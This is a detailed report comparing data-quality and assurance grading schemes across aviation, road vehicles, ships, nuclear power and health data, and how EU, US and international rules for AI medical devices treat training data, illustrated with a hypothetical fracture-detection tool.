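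DSALs are now among those requirements. Engineers must establish and justify each DSAL, trace it through the levels of the design, and use the tables of treatments to show that they have satisfied it. The advice on how to assign a DSAL is in the second volume, where the club only suggests ways to conform. Two companies could therefore use different matrices and both conform to version 4.0.

A new principle, which may matter more for machine learning, requires developers to keep their assurance valid through every change, including reuse of the data and new purposes for the system. They must also monitor how people use the system and, when the use changes, analyse the effect on its assurance. If emergency departments began using a tool meant for adults on children, this principle would require a new analysis, as AIST's guideline does. Developers must also consider whether missing or hidden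 data could affect safety.

The first volume contains little about machine learning. The club warns that training data can be biased, deliberately poisoned or incomplete, and considers it particularly important for AI that someone can explain what the data are for and how they affect the system. Two chapters of the second volume cover AI and machine learning, and the club plans further work on both.

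In an appendix to version 3.7, the Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that engineers design systems to make dangerous events rare, so ordinary data collection may never capture one. Developers can add artificial examples, but these may make the system worse in normal conditions. The Club also advises them not to use data from the same sources, environments or simulators for both training and independent checks. If the maker of the fracture tool takes both sets of images from the same two hospitals, it goes against this advice.

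The advice in that appendix is the same for every DSAL. The club also concedes that it is hard to quantify how much data is enough, and that engineers have no agreed way to show they have reduced the risk from data as far as is reasonably practicable. A maker that correctly arrives at DSAL 3 will know that its argument must be rigorous, but not how many children's X-rays it needs to support that argument.

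### What is wrong with risk matrices

Tables like the DSAL matrix are used in many industries but have attracted serious criticism. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Each cell covers a wide range, so very different risks can get the same rating. A smaller risk can even get a higher rating than a larger one. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is common in safety work, Cox found that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

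A calculation shows how this could happen with DSALs. Suppose that a project defines high likelihood as more than a 10% chance of an accident per year, medium as 1% to 10%, and low as less than 1%. It finds three faults in its data:

| Fault | Chance per year | Serious injuries if it happens | Expected injuries per year | DSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 3 |
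| C | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 2 |

Fault A will probably injure more than four times as many people as fault B, but B gets the higher level and nine more "highly recommended" measures. A and C have the same level, although A is 90 times worse by this calculation. People may reasonably care more about an accident that injures ten at once than about ten separate injuries, which could justify ranking B above A, but it is much harder to justify giving A and C the same level.

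The thresholds in this example are invented. Nobody can test the club's default matrix for such reversals because its default likelihoods have no numbers, but that is no reason to think the matrix avoids them.

The guidance lets projects change the definitions of severity and likelihood, and even the matrix itself. Whether or not they change anything, projects should confirm that the matrix suits the application, and they must record any customised approach in their data safety plan. In version 3.4 (2022), the Safety-Critical Systems Club added a paragraph encouraging project-specific approaches.

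Tailoring can fix a poor definition. The maker of the fracture tool could specify that the definition counts all injuries over the product's lifetime. It could also work through a few pairs of faults, as in the table above, and change any cell that ranks them badly. But a matrix with five possible results will always give some very different risks the same level. Tailoring also makes levels harder to compare, because one company's DSAL 2 may be another's DSAL 3, so a hospital that receives a DSAL from a supplier needs the definitions as well as the number.

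### Aviation: a level for maps, but not for training data

Aviation gives some data a level of their own. DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data, has three data process assurance levels. Companies choose the level according to the worst effect that faulty data could have on the aircraft. International rules have long used three matching classes of data, with a limit on the probability that an item becomes corrupted without anyone noticing:

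| Data process assurance level | Worst effect of faulty data | Class of data | Traditional limit on undetected corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophic or hazardous | Critical | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | Major or minor | Essential | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | No effect on safety | Routine | 10⁻³ |

The numbering is the reverse of the DSAL scale, so level 1 is the strictest. Someone who moves between the two industries could easily misread it.

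Users specify other requirements besides the assurance level. In a glossary entry based on the previous edition, DO-200A, the Safety-Critical Systems Club lists accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The level mainly concerns how well companies protect the data while they copy, convert and deliver them. The accident at Kathmandu shows why the other requirements matter, since a supplier could have copied the wrong coordinates without error.

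Engineers often protect data with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that changes if the data change. The club considers that engineers can largely discount undetected corruption if every company in the chain preserves a strong checksum and somebody verifies it at the end. The maker of the fracture tool could easily do the same for its 40,000 images. A correct checksum would show that nobody had altered an image or label since the radiologist finished work, but not that the label was right.

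EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives training data the same assurance level as the component that contains the model, instead of assigning the data a separate level. For airborne equipment, these levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) requires developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate and then write quality requirements for the data. These cover the data's origin, labelling, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, as well as the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The levels in the title describe the AI's role rather than data quality. At level 1 the AI assists a human, and at level 2 it works in a team with one.

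The AI's role and the assurance level together determine which of EASA's objectives apply and how strictly. As in conventional aviation software, a higher level generally means more objectives and more checks by someone independent of the developer. EASA also expected to restrict machine learning at levels A and B until engineers had more experience with it. AIST similarly advises redesigning a system if its learned component would need AISL 3 or 4, so at the strictest levels both steer developers away from machine learning rather than toward a better dataset.

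The concept paper was not binding. EASA followed it in November 2025 with a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment until February 2026. Meanwhile, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to help companies get approval for aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard also links the work on data to the assurance level of the component.

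DO-200B's levels don't carry over to machine-learning data because they suit single facts, such as the surveyed position of a runway. A model that recognises runways in camera images depends less on any one image than on what the whole set covers. What the set must cover depends on the component's function, so it is sensible to base the data requirements on that function.

### Road vehicles

Car makers also base their requirements for data on the system that uses it. ISO 26262, their main functional-safety standard, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D (the strictest). Engineers rate each dangerous situation for severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly avoid the harm. The standard sets the level with a table, which gives the same results as adding the three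 ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose an automatic braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian. In ordinary traffic the ratings might be 3, 4 and 3, which gives ASIL D. On a snow-covered road in a mild climate, exposure might be only 2, which lowers the total to 8 and the level to B. When one safety goal covers both situations, it takes the higher level, so the requirement to recognise pedestrians has ASIL D in all weathers. The snowy images have to support that requirement, even though level B alone would have justified less care over them.

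ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It includes a dataset life cycle in which developers write requirements for the data, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset. They also analyse how faults in the dataset could make the system unsafe. The ASIL applies to the safety requirement the AI has to meet, and the dataset has no separate scale. Developers have to argue that their data are good enough for that requirement, and ISO doesn't set a number of images for any ASIL.

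Such an argument can only be provisional. The Safety-Critical Systems Club notes that a self-driving car may meet an effectively infinite range of situations, while any dataset is finite. It therefore considers a process for extending the system when it encounters something unknown to be crucial, and refers to ISO 21448, another road-vehicle standard, for an example. A dataset that seemed adequate at launch may prove inadequate after a year on the road, even if nobody has changed it.

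### Ships

Ship owners rely on classification societies to check vessels against technical rules. One of these societies, Bureau Veritas, published its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* in October 2025. The guidelines contain two graded scales, but these describe how work is divided between the system and the crew, not the quality of the data. Degrees of automation run from A0, where the system takes no action, to A4, where it acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. Degrees of human oversight run from H1, where a human starts each action and can intervene in real time, to H4, where humans can react only after an incident. The fracture tool would probably be rated A1, since it gives the doctor information and takes no action itself, and H1 for oversight.

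The rules for collecting data don't depend on these degrees, although a gap in the data would be more dangerous in an A4 system, which nobody is watching, than in an A1 system. Developers should document and justify every dataset, keep it traceable and record its known biases. Training data should represent real operating conditions "as far as possible".

Differences between systems should appear in the risk assessment. For each hazard, such as poor input data, developers list the causes, consequences and safeguards, and rate the severity as low, medium or high if they can. They must justify each safeguard they adopt and explain why they left others out. The assessment therefore produces safeguards chosen for the particular ship rather than a data level. This is flexible, but it gives buyers no simple way to compare suppliers.

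One of the required documents could show the fracture tool's weakness more directly than a level would. In it, Bureau Veritas expects developers to list foreseeable misuses as well as the intended use. Its example is an autonomous navigation system for international waters, whose misuses include sailing in ice and on inland waterways. If the fracture tool's maker sold it for adults only, the document would have to list "use on children" as a misuse, and a doctor could act on that without knowing anything about data levels.

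The term "data coverage" in the same example can easily mislead. One condition for operating the ship is at least 90% data coverage from all its sensors, which presumably means that the radar, cameras and other instruments are delivering data. A ship could meet this condition in icy waters even if its training data contained no ice.

Bureau Veritas also gives an example of a conflict of interest. A company that supplies the data and helps to evaluate the model may select data that favour the model, so an independent team should review data quality. Such a review seems worth including at every level of any scale.

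### Nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The report recommends that engineers consider the whole system, including its operators, before they analyse the hazards of the AI component. This is because people often cannot specify exactly how the component should behave, and testing provides only limited evidence about a component whose workings they cannot inspect.

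British nuclear engineers put safety functions into categories A to C and the equipment that performs them into classes 1 to 3, where A and 1 are the most important. If they applied Adelard's advice within that scheme, the class of a system would presumably determine the requirements for its training data. A model that predicts when a pump needs maintenance could then use less thoroughly checked data than one that helps to control a reactor, particularly if an engineer can verify each prediction before acting on it.

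Adelard is more specific about the content of the data than the general call for "representative" data. It says training data should match the model's task in both the types of case and how common each type is. Test data should be completely independent and represent the items of concern, but the proportions of those items may differ from those in the training data. The fracture tool's test set could therefore include many more children, or many more faint fractures, than an emergency department normally sees. The maker would then have to weight the results by how common each case is, as with the extra images of snow in Tokyo.

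Adelard also assumes, except where it states otherwise, that developers finish training before they install the system. A system that kept learning could adapt to new conditions, but its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Continuous learning would make any data level hard to maintain too, because if the fracture tool learned from each new patient, its dataset's grade would be out of date within a day.

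## Which graded scales exist for health data, and what do they rate?

Engineers in aviation and car-making start from the harm that bad data could do. The designers of the main scales for health data start from data that already exist, which hospitals usually collected to treat patients or to get paid. Their scales describe those data for people who may want to reuse them, and none sets a required level from possible harm. The grades are all achieved levels, but they rate quite different things:

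| Scale | Levels | Who assigns the grade | What it mainly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data quality and utility label | The European Commission has yet to fix the scale | The organisation that holds the data | Documentation, content, processes and access |
| Data utility framework of Health Data Research UK | Bronze to Platinum for each dimension, with White below Bronze | Mostly the organisation that holds the data | Documentation, content and access |
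| NHS Data Quality Maturity Index | A score from 0 to 100 | A national NHS body | Content |
| Maturity model of the European Medicines Agency | Steps towards automated quality control | Organisations can use it as a guide | Processes |

### The European label

The European Health Data Space is an EU system for sharing health data, both to treat patients and for "secondary use", such as research or training an AI model. A public catalogue describes each dataset available for secondary use. A researcher or company applies to a national health data access body and, if granted a permit, works on the data in a secure computing environment. The maker of the fracture tool could look for children's X-rays in the catalogue, but would have to choose a dataset from its description, because it couldn't open the images without a permit.

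The label is meant to help with that choice. Article 78 of the regulation, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, lists six elements:

| Element | What the label covers | What this rates |
|---|---|---|
| Data documentation | Metadata (information about the data), data dictionary, formats, source | Documentation |
| Technical quality | Completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness, consistency | Content |
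| Quality management | Maturity of the processes, including audits and checks for bias | Processes |
| Coverage | Period, population, how well the sample represents that population, how long an average person stays in the data | Content |
| Access and provision | Delay before new data enter the dataset, and the wait after a permit | Access |
| Modifications | Merged or added data, and links to other datasets | Documentation |

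The data holder applies the label, which is optional except for datasets collected and processed with public funding. Article 78 doesn't require anyone else to check the label before it appears. An access body has to assess the dataset only if it has reason to believe the label is inaccurate, and must revoke the label if the dataset fails the quality requirements. This should deter crude exaggeration, but it is less likely to catch an honest label that is wrong because nobody has noticed a gap in the dataset.

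The regulation came into force in March 2025, but no dataset can have the official label yet. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to decide what the label will look like and how it will work, and must take the EU AI Act's data rules into account. On 18 September 2026, it adopted a related act on the catalogue's descriptions, according to Europalov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU law. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) gives March 2027 and March 2029 as the main dates from which the regulation applies. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029.

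### What QUANTUM has designed

The Commission funded a project called QUANTUM to develop the label. Sciensano, the Belgian public health institute that took part, gives the project's dates as January 2024 to June 2026 on its page *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*.

QUANTUM started with 54 dimensions of data quality from the literature and from experts. Proietti Mercuri, Bernal Delgado and colleagues, in *Consensus process for a data quality and utility label*, describe how a panel of experts reduced them to 12. The panel rated each dimension on a nine-point scale in two rounds, and the team tested statistically how much the experts agreed. QUANTUM then attached measures and values to the dimensions in *Deliverable 1.1 Specification of the data sets' quality and utility label* (2025). Two online surveys asked how relevant the measures were, how much weight each should have and how to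 define the levels for a dataset.

*Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*, the project's page in the EU research database CORDIS, lists consensus on "metrics, value ranges and thresholds" among the project's achievements. Consensus is useful for a label that many countries must accept, but a vote can establish only which thresholds experts find reasonable, not whether models get worse below them. Becker and colleagues proposed looking for tipping points to find that out.

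QUANTUM also rates the data holder. Its *Deliverable 1.2 Specification for the assessment of data holders´ maturity* (2025) contains a Data Holders' Maturity Model, which rates how well prepared an organisation is to manage data and their quality. SNOMED International, which maintains a standard vocabulary for medical records, describes a model of the same name with ten dimensions and five levels. The levels run from "Initial", where an organisation has no formal processes, to "Optimised", where its processes are fully automated and it keeps improving them. They closely resemble the Capability Maturity Model's levels and, like them, don't depend on what the data contain.

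QUANTUM's label has to work for any type of data and any use, from blood samples to scans, so its software doesn't measure the data. Holders assess their datasets with their own tools and enter the results. In its help page *We have no specific report on quality checks*, QUANTUM advises holders that they can mark accuracy as "documented" if they could show on request which check they made and how. By itself, that answer records that someone checked the accuracy but not what they found, so a holder who found 2% of labels wrong could give the same answer as one who found 20% wrong.

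Holders may also measure the same dimension differently, because QUANTUM's *DQU Guidelines* offer examples and a reporting template for each dimension but do not require a single method. The guidelines leave the method open because holders already work in different ways. Sánchez-García, Proietti Mercuri and colleagues (2026), in *Landscape analysis towards data quality and utility labelling*, surveyed 27 institutions in 13 European countries and found that they used a mixture of in-house software, commercial products, open-source tools and manual checks. Their literature search found 66 tools, about half of them specific to one type of data. A compulsory method might have excluded many holders. But without one, two datasets may get the same completeness score from different calculations, much as Jung and colleagues found with the ISO/IEC formulas.

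The project tested the label twice, first on a small scale and then, from April to December 2025, with a larger group of data holders. ITACA-UPV, the Valencia institute that built the software, reports that more than 30 institutions took part and that the tests validated the system. Belien, Boiten and colleagues write in *Deliverable 3.1. Assessment report on the implementation process* that the larger test was meant to find out whether holders could use the tool, what hindered them and how ready their institutions were. This is a sensible first test of a label that thousands of organisations may have to apply, but it doesn't address whether a dataset with a better label makes a better model.

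Holders may also lack the staff. *Health Data Quality Skill Gaps and Training Needs* (Declerck, Eklund and colleagues, 2026) reports survey answers from 64 people at 44 organisations in 18 countries. Of the 64 respondents, 44 (69%) said their organisation had no data quality manager or team, and only ten reported clearly defined roles for data quality. The survey dates from early 2024, so things may have improved, but the team recruited through QUANTUM's own network and similar communities, whose members probably care more about data quality than most. Declerck and colleagues warn that without more investment in skills, labelling could become "a box-ticking exercise".

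*CancerWatch* describes a European project for cancer registries that already uses QUANTUM-based labels along with its own checks. One check compares the numbers of new cancer cases and cancer deaths, which can reveal that a registry is missing patients. A label that works for any type of data can't include a check like this, so specialists will probably have to add their own.

### Two British scales

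Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the national institute for health data science, had a graded framework several years earlier. *Development of a data utility framework to support effective health data curation* (Gordon, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) describes how HDR UK staff developed it. *Updates to the Data Utility Framework v2* (2020) sets out the second version, which grades each dimension Bronze, Silver, Gold or Platinum and labels a dataset that misses Bronze "White". HDR UK called this version a work in progress and planned another update for 2021.

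One dimension, documentation completeness, is the proportion of required metadata that is available in the expected format. A dataset's grade can therefore improve when missing metadata is added, even if the data don't change. HDR UK also intended to use the framework to evaluate its research hubs, which had received public investment to improve health data. Giving credit for better documentation is reasonable for that purpose, since poor documentation is one reason researchers can't use existing data.

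The framework also covers technical quality, access and coverage. Coverage mostly concerns how much of a patient's route through the health service the data record, and for how long. Long follow-up would help the maker of the fracture tool check its labels against later X-rays. But a dataset that followed every adult for ten years could earn a high grade even if it included no children.

HDR UK's framework and the European label share many criteria, including documentation, access times and how long people stay in the data. HDR UK also helped to write QUANTUM's maturity specification. HDR UK's ratings were designed for the Health Data Research Gateway, an online catalogue that opened in 2020 and had a major new release in 2024. With an old Gold or Platinum rating, it is worth checking the date and which version of the framework was used for the rating.

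The NHS Data Quality Maturity Index is much narrower. NHS Digital, which merged into NHS England in 2023, designed it to show hospitals and other providers how good the records they submit to national datasets are. For each provider and dataset, the formula is:

DQMI = (mean of the item scores) × coverage

An item is a field such as date of birth, and its score is the percentage of records in which the field contains a valid value. The index is the mean item score multiplied by coverage, the share of expected data that arrived. If a hospital scores 99%, 97% and 92% on three items, the mean is 96%. The index is then 96 if all the expected data arrived, and 72 if only 75% did.

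Despite its name, the index measures content rather than maturity. The measure is limited, since a date of birth that is valid but wrong still earns full credit. A hospital that treats no children can score 100, because the formula doesn't specify who the patients should be. However, a national body calculates the index from the records themselves, in the same way for every provider, which is an advantage over the European label.

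### Maturity without data quality

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, published a data quality framework in 2023 for the evidence that regulators use. The framework separates the systems and processes behind the data, the data themselves, and their fit with a particular question. Under the framework, people can judge relevance only once they know the question. As *Lessons Learned From European Health Data Projects With Cancer Use Cases* explains, the framework also includes a maturity model to guide organisations towards more automated quality control.

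The higher levels of that model therefore rate how an organisation manages quality. Automation can make checks faster and more consistent, and a regulator that receives data from many sources has good reason to encourage it. But an automated check would flag that children were missing from the fracture tool's data only if somebody had first written a rule about age.

"Maturity" has drifted even further from data in a scale for clinical machine learning. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care*, reviewed studies of how developers deploy and maintain such systems. They screened 1,268 records, read 62 papers in full and kept 19. They then sorted the 19 studies, some of which involved several models, by two practices:

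| Maturity | Does anyone monitor performance continuously? | How does retraining happen? | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | It doesn't | 5 |
| Partial | Yes | Engineers schedule it | 1 |
| Full | Yes | A fall in performance triggers it | 13 |

The review covered only papers about this style of engineering, and 12 of the 19 studies used existing databases to test a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of clinical machine learning is mature. Eight of those 12 were in the "full" group. Only three studies reported external validation, which means testing a model on data that played no part in its development. All three were in the "full" group, but the other ten studies in that group reported no external test. Li and colleagues also warn that the papers varied in how well they described their systems, so some practices were hard to verify.

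One of the five "low" systems was Oravizio, a Finnish medical device that predicts the risks of joint replacement surgery. Its makers had locked the model so it could not change after release, in line with EU rules for medical devices. The low grade doesn't mean that its data were poor or its predictions unsafe. Li and colleagues accept that locked models are stable and predictable, though they may become outdated, and that retraining can introduce new errors if, for example, a hospital changes how it records data. The scale gives automatic retraining its top grade, whereas Adelard considered it infeasible in most cases to show that a system that keeps learning is safe.

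If the maker of the fracture tool trained its model on 5,000 well-labelled children's fractures, then locked it and did not monitor it, the tool would rank as "low". If the maker monitored the original model and retrained it on adult X-rays whenever performance fell, the tool would rank as "full". A children's hospital would do better to start with the first tool, although that tool would still need monitoring.

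### A high grade without the children's fractures

Suppose the maker searches the European catalogue for wrist X-rays and finds two datasets. One comes from a group of four general hospitals and the other from a children's hospital in the same region. All the details are invented:

| | General hospitals | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Full data dictionary, standard formats | Partial data dictionary |
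| Technical quality | 99.5% of fields filled, no duplicates | 93% of fields filled, some duplicates |
| Quality management | Outside audit every year | No formal process |
| Coverage | 60,000 images, 2018–2025, ages 2 to 97 | 9,000 images, 2012–2025, ages 0 to 15 |
| Wait after a permit | 3 weeks | 5 months |
| Modifications | Linked to later X-rays, links documented | None |
| Fractures in children aged 2 to 15 | 45 | 2,600 |

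The general hospitals get the higher grade under almost any way of combining the first six rows. The last row, which covers children's fractures, is not one of the label's elements. The general hospitals see few injured children because ambulances in this region take them to the children's hospital.

The label for the general hospitals would be accurate. Their patients are aged 2 to 97, and the sample may represent those patients perfectly. An access body that investigated would find no reason to revoke the label. The age range shows only that the data include at least one patient aged 2 and one aged 97, but a reader could easily infer from it that there are plenty of children.

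The lower-graded dataset has faults too. Its dictionary is partial, so the maker may not be able to tell whether "fracture" came from a radiologist's report or a billing code. All the images come from one hospital, so they would fail the earlier criterion of at least five hospitals. The maker would probably have to use this dataset, ask the hospital how it assigned the labels, and look for similar datasets. If the maker had set the catalogue to hide lower grades, it would miss this dataset.

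*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) distinguishes dimensions of the data's content, such as completeness and plausibility, from dimensions of access, such as availability. QUANTUM's *Does the time to access truly reflect data quality?* agrees that access time isn't a property of the data but notes that it can be critical when someone is choosing a dataset. That is reasonable for the maker of a tool, which has a budget and a deadline. A hospital that later buys the tool has no reason to care how long the maker waited, so a grade that includes access time would slightly mislead the hospital.

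### General labels or fitness for a use?

One argument for a general label is that data holders can't predict who will use their data. The same wrist X-rays could help to train a fracture tool, study arthritis or estimate children's bone age. *Towards a data quality framework for EOSC*, written for a European scheme to share research data, proposes that whoever manages the data should make sure they suit the purpose if it is known, and otherwise give users the information they need to judge for themselves. A common label also lets a maker search hundreds of datasets and rule out the undocumented ones before paying for any.

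Critics can object, in line with the ISO/IEC definition, that a dataset has quality only in relation to a use. *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care* likewise defines quality by the user's expectations. The European legislators seem to have agreed, since the regulation, as quoted in slides by Wilińska of the University of Vienna, defines data quality as the degree to which data suit "their intended primary use and secondary use". The regulation also defines the label as a diagram with a scale, so a data holder has to rate a dataset's suitability before anyone has specified its use.

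Fitness for a use is expensive to specify. EuCanImage, a European project to build AI for cancer imaging, did so for seven clinical tasks, such as telling benign from malignant lesions in mammograms. García-Lezana, Bobowicz and colleagues (2025), in *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology*, report that ten to 20 doctors met every two weeks for a year, and that smaller groups then met every two weeks for another six months. They settled on between eight and 39 clinical variables per task and sorted them into three levels:

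- Minimal: the essential pathology results, such as whether a lesion was cancer, which a basic model needs as its correct answers.
- Mandatory: further variables that more advanced models should use together with the images.
- Recommended: extra details, such as risk factors for breast cancer, that only some hospitals could supply.

These levels are much more informative to a developer than a general grade because each is tied to what the developer could build with the data. However, they cover only which variables are present, so the project would still need to check separately whether it had enough patients of each kind. Hospitals also could not hold 18 months of meetings for every possible use of their records.

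As a compromise, QUANTUM's *Towards Fitness-for-purpose assessment in HealthData@EU* (2026) proposes that people who have used a dataset score how well it served their purpose, and that the catalogue show these scores beside the general label. The access body would check each report, and the data holder could respond before publication. The team based the design on 14 interviews, a workshop with 20 participants and a review by outside experts. It deferred decisions on the scoring method, whether feedback should be compulsory and how narrowly to define a purpose.

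The last of these may determine whether the scores are useful. The proposed purposes are broad, with AI training and testing included under scientific research. A company that had built an excellent fracture tool for adults could truthfully give the general hospitals' data five stars for AI training, and that rating might make the maker of a children's tool even more confident in choosing the same data. QUANTUM also proposes written comments, which would be more helpful than the scores if they mentioned the patients' ages. New datasets would have no scores.

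The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different decisions. A general label is a reasonable way to decide which datasets to look at, but a poor basis for deciding that one is good enough for a particular medical product. That decision takes criteria like those for the children's version of the fracture tool. Holders could make the first decision easier, without knowing the use, by publishing counts instead of ranges. A hospital could quickly produce a small table of image counts by age band, sex, diagnosis and type of X-ray machine, which would let the maker see the 45 fractures at once. The hospital would have to merge very small groups to protect patients' privacy.

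## Do regulators accept a data grade as proof?

The maker of the fracture tool can use grades to choose its data, but it can't sell the tool until a regulator or an authorised assessor has accepted its evidence. None of the main EU, US and international rules for AI medical devices lets a manufacturer submit a data grade in place of that evidence. EU law comes closest, because it presumes that companies following certain official standards comply with the AI Act, but the standard on datasets is unfinished.

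### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and the fracture tool would almost certainly be one. Under Article 10, its training, validation and test data must be relevant to the intended purpose and "sufficiently representative". As far as possible, they must also be complete for that purpose and contain no errors. The maker must also assess whether the data are suitable, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps.

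Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds, and the Act does not divide high-risk systems into levels. The same wording covers a fracture tool and a cancer tool, so each maker has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means for its product and convince an assessor that its data meets that standard.

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) compares nine dimensions of data quality with the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It finds provisions in the AI Act for all of them except timeliness and accessibility. It also finds that engineers often judge completeness record by record, while the Act also considers whether the data cover the population. An engineer could therefore judge the fracture tool's 40,000 images complete when they are legally incomplete, but only if the tool's intended purpose includes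 children. A maker that limited the tool to adults could much more easily argue that the images are complete.

The GDPR can also work against coverage, because it limits personal data to what is necessary. A maker that deleted patients' ages to protect their privacy could no longer show how many children its data included. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act eases this conflict a little. It extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

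Article 10 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 10. The European Parliament wanted the necessary standards and support to be in place first.

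Tools already on sale by that date generally come under the new duties only if their makers later change the design significantly. A hospital that buys the fracture tool in 2027 could use it for years without anyone having assessed its data under Article 10. In the meantime, EU medical device law already requires clinical evidence and risk management. The Commission will be able to limit AI Act duties that duplicate device law, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the two sets of rules will continue to coexist.

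### The unfinished standard on datasets

The AI Act relies on "harmonised" standards to translate its general wording into terms engineers can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the Commission's request. When the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's standard on quality management (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

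CEN-CENELEC's standard on datasets, prEN 18284 (*Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*), was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg list. Its published scope includes metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but doesn't mention levels.

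James Davenport, who chairs the working group, outlined the June 2025 draft in his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft has separate chapters for raw data and labels, and each covers deliberate corruption and bias. Another chapter calls for the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably means that test cases should differ from training cases in substance, so two X-rays of the same wrist taken a minute apart should not be split between the two sets. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise phrases in the Act such as "strictly necessary", and "sufficiently representative" looks no easier to standardise.

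To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on some AI standards, including the drafts on datasets and bias, if the public consultation before it has a positive result. Comments from that consultation then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Critics quoted by the law firm CMS say that the shorter process weakens the principle of consensus. The hurry is understandable, since companies need something to work from before the new deadlines. But if a children's hospital pointed out during the consultation that the metrics could fail to detect that an age group was missing from the data, the first version might be published without a fix.

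Even a finished standard would give the fracture tool's maker less assurance than a grade seems to offer. The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and authorities can still challenge it. If the standard explains how to measure representativeness but leaves the threshold to the maker, someone will still have to judge whether 40 children's fractures are enough.

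### What medical device makers have to show

Medical regulators have been more specific than the AI Act, although much of their guidance is not binding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from many countries coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice the same year. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, reported that the draft principles were identical to a text that the US, UK and Canadian regulators had issued in 2021.

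IMDRF is working on a longer document, N93. The working group has one chair from the FDA and one from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), according to its web page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*. The April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, describes what manufacturers should consider from planning to withdrawal. IMDRF states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

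ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. According to the final draft, it doesn't change the requirements of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2025). IEC PAS 63621, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, published in March 2026, is a specification for managing the data used to train and test a device's model (IEC, 2026).

| Document | What the manufacturer should show about data |
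|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | How it collected, cleaned and labelled the development and test data, how it kept them apart, and how well they represent the intended patients |
| IMDRF principles | That the data represent the intended patients, the test data are independent of the training data, and the source of the "right answers" suits the purpose |
| IMDRF draft framework N93 | Also the rules for including and excluding cases, the range of equipment and sites, the history of the data, and a justification for artificial data |
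| ISO/TS 24971-2 | How the data could contribute to harm, how the maker controls that risk, and whether the model meets acceptance criteria set at the start |
| IEC PAS 63621 | Which characteristics of the data matter for the intended use and why, the acceptance criterion for each, and the results of the checks |

None of these calls for a data level. They call for something closer to the criteria for the children's version of the fracture tool, with a stated use, a measure and a threshold that the maker has to defend.

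A regulator ties evidence closely to a product's intended use. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, software that marks fractures near the wrist end of the radius, one of the two forearm bones. The maker submitted a study of the software's own performance on 1,000 X-rays and another in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without its help. The authorisation covered only adults, so it did not support using the software on children, however good the adult data were.

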